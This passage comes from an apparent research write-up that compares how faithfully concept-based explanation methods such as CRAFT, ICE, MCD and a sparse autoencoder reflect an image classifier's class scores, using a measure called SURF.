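| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |

The sparse autoencoder did best, but its error still corresponds to moving almost a fifth of the probability to the wrong classes. It did worse than MCD at predicting attributes of faces, where its concepts gave the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 96.6% for MCD's. Its age estimates differed from the model's by 3.7 years on average.

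CRAFT's error is close to that of the completely random explanation, which seems hard to reconcile with CRAFT's success in helping people predict a classifier's output. One cause, according to Kumar and Ahuja, is that CRAFT learns the concepts for each class from pictures assigned to that class, while SURF also applies them to pictures of all the other classes. CRAFT's Sobol indices are also shares of variance, so they may have the wrong scale for a sum of class scores. With about a hundred classes, scores that are all too small give nearly equal probabilities even when the top class is right. But scale can't explain all of the error, because it doesn't affect the order of the classes, which CRAFT also reproduces poorly.

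The result of 0.878 is therefore weak evidence that CRAFT was wrong about the dirt and the ski trousers, and better evidence that a reader could not use CRAFT's concepts and importance scores to work out why the classifier ranked "shovel" above every other class.

HU-MCD, which uses SAM's segments, had a smaller error than CRAFT and ICE, which do not, so avoiding segments is not enough to make an explanation faithful. HU-MCD was also slightly more faithful than MCD, the version without segments, when both had few concepts, but MCD was more faithful when they had more. The calculations in both HU-MCD and MCD include a remainder that no concept covers and a user cannot interpret, so the concepts a person sees account for less than the scores suggest.

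Finding more concepts did not reliably help the other methods. CRAFT and ICE improved little or became worse, and the autoencoder's error fell at first and then fluctuated.

SURF applies only to a model's final layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of the activations. Earlier layers affect the output in more complicated ways, and Kumar and Ahuja leave them for future work. If a feature for danger appeared only in an earlier layer, a researcher would have to change its strength there, run the rest of the model and compare the effect with that of changing a feature for knives.
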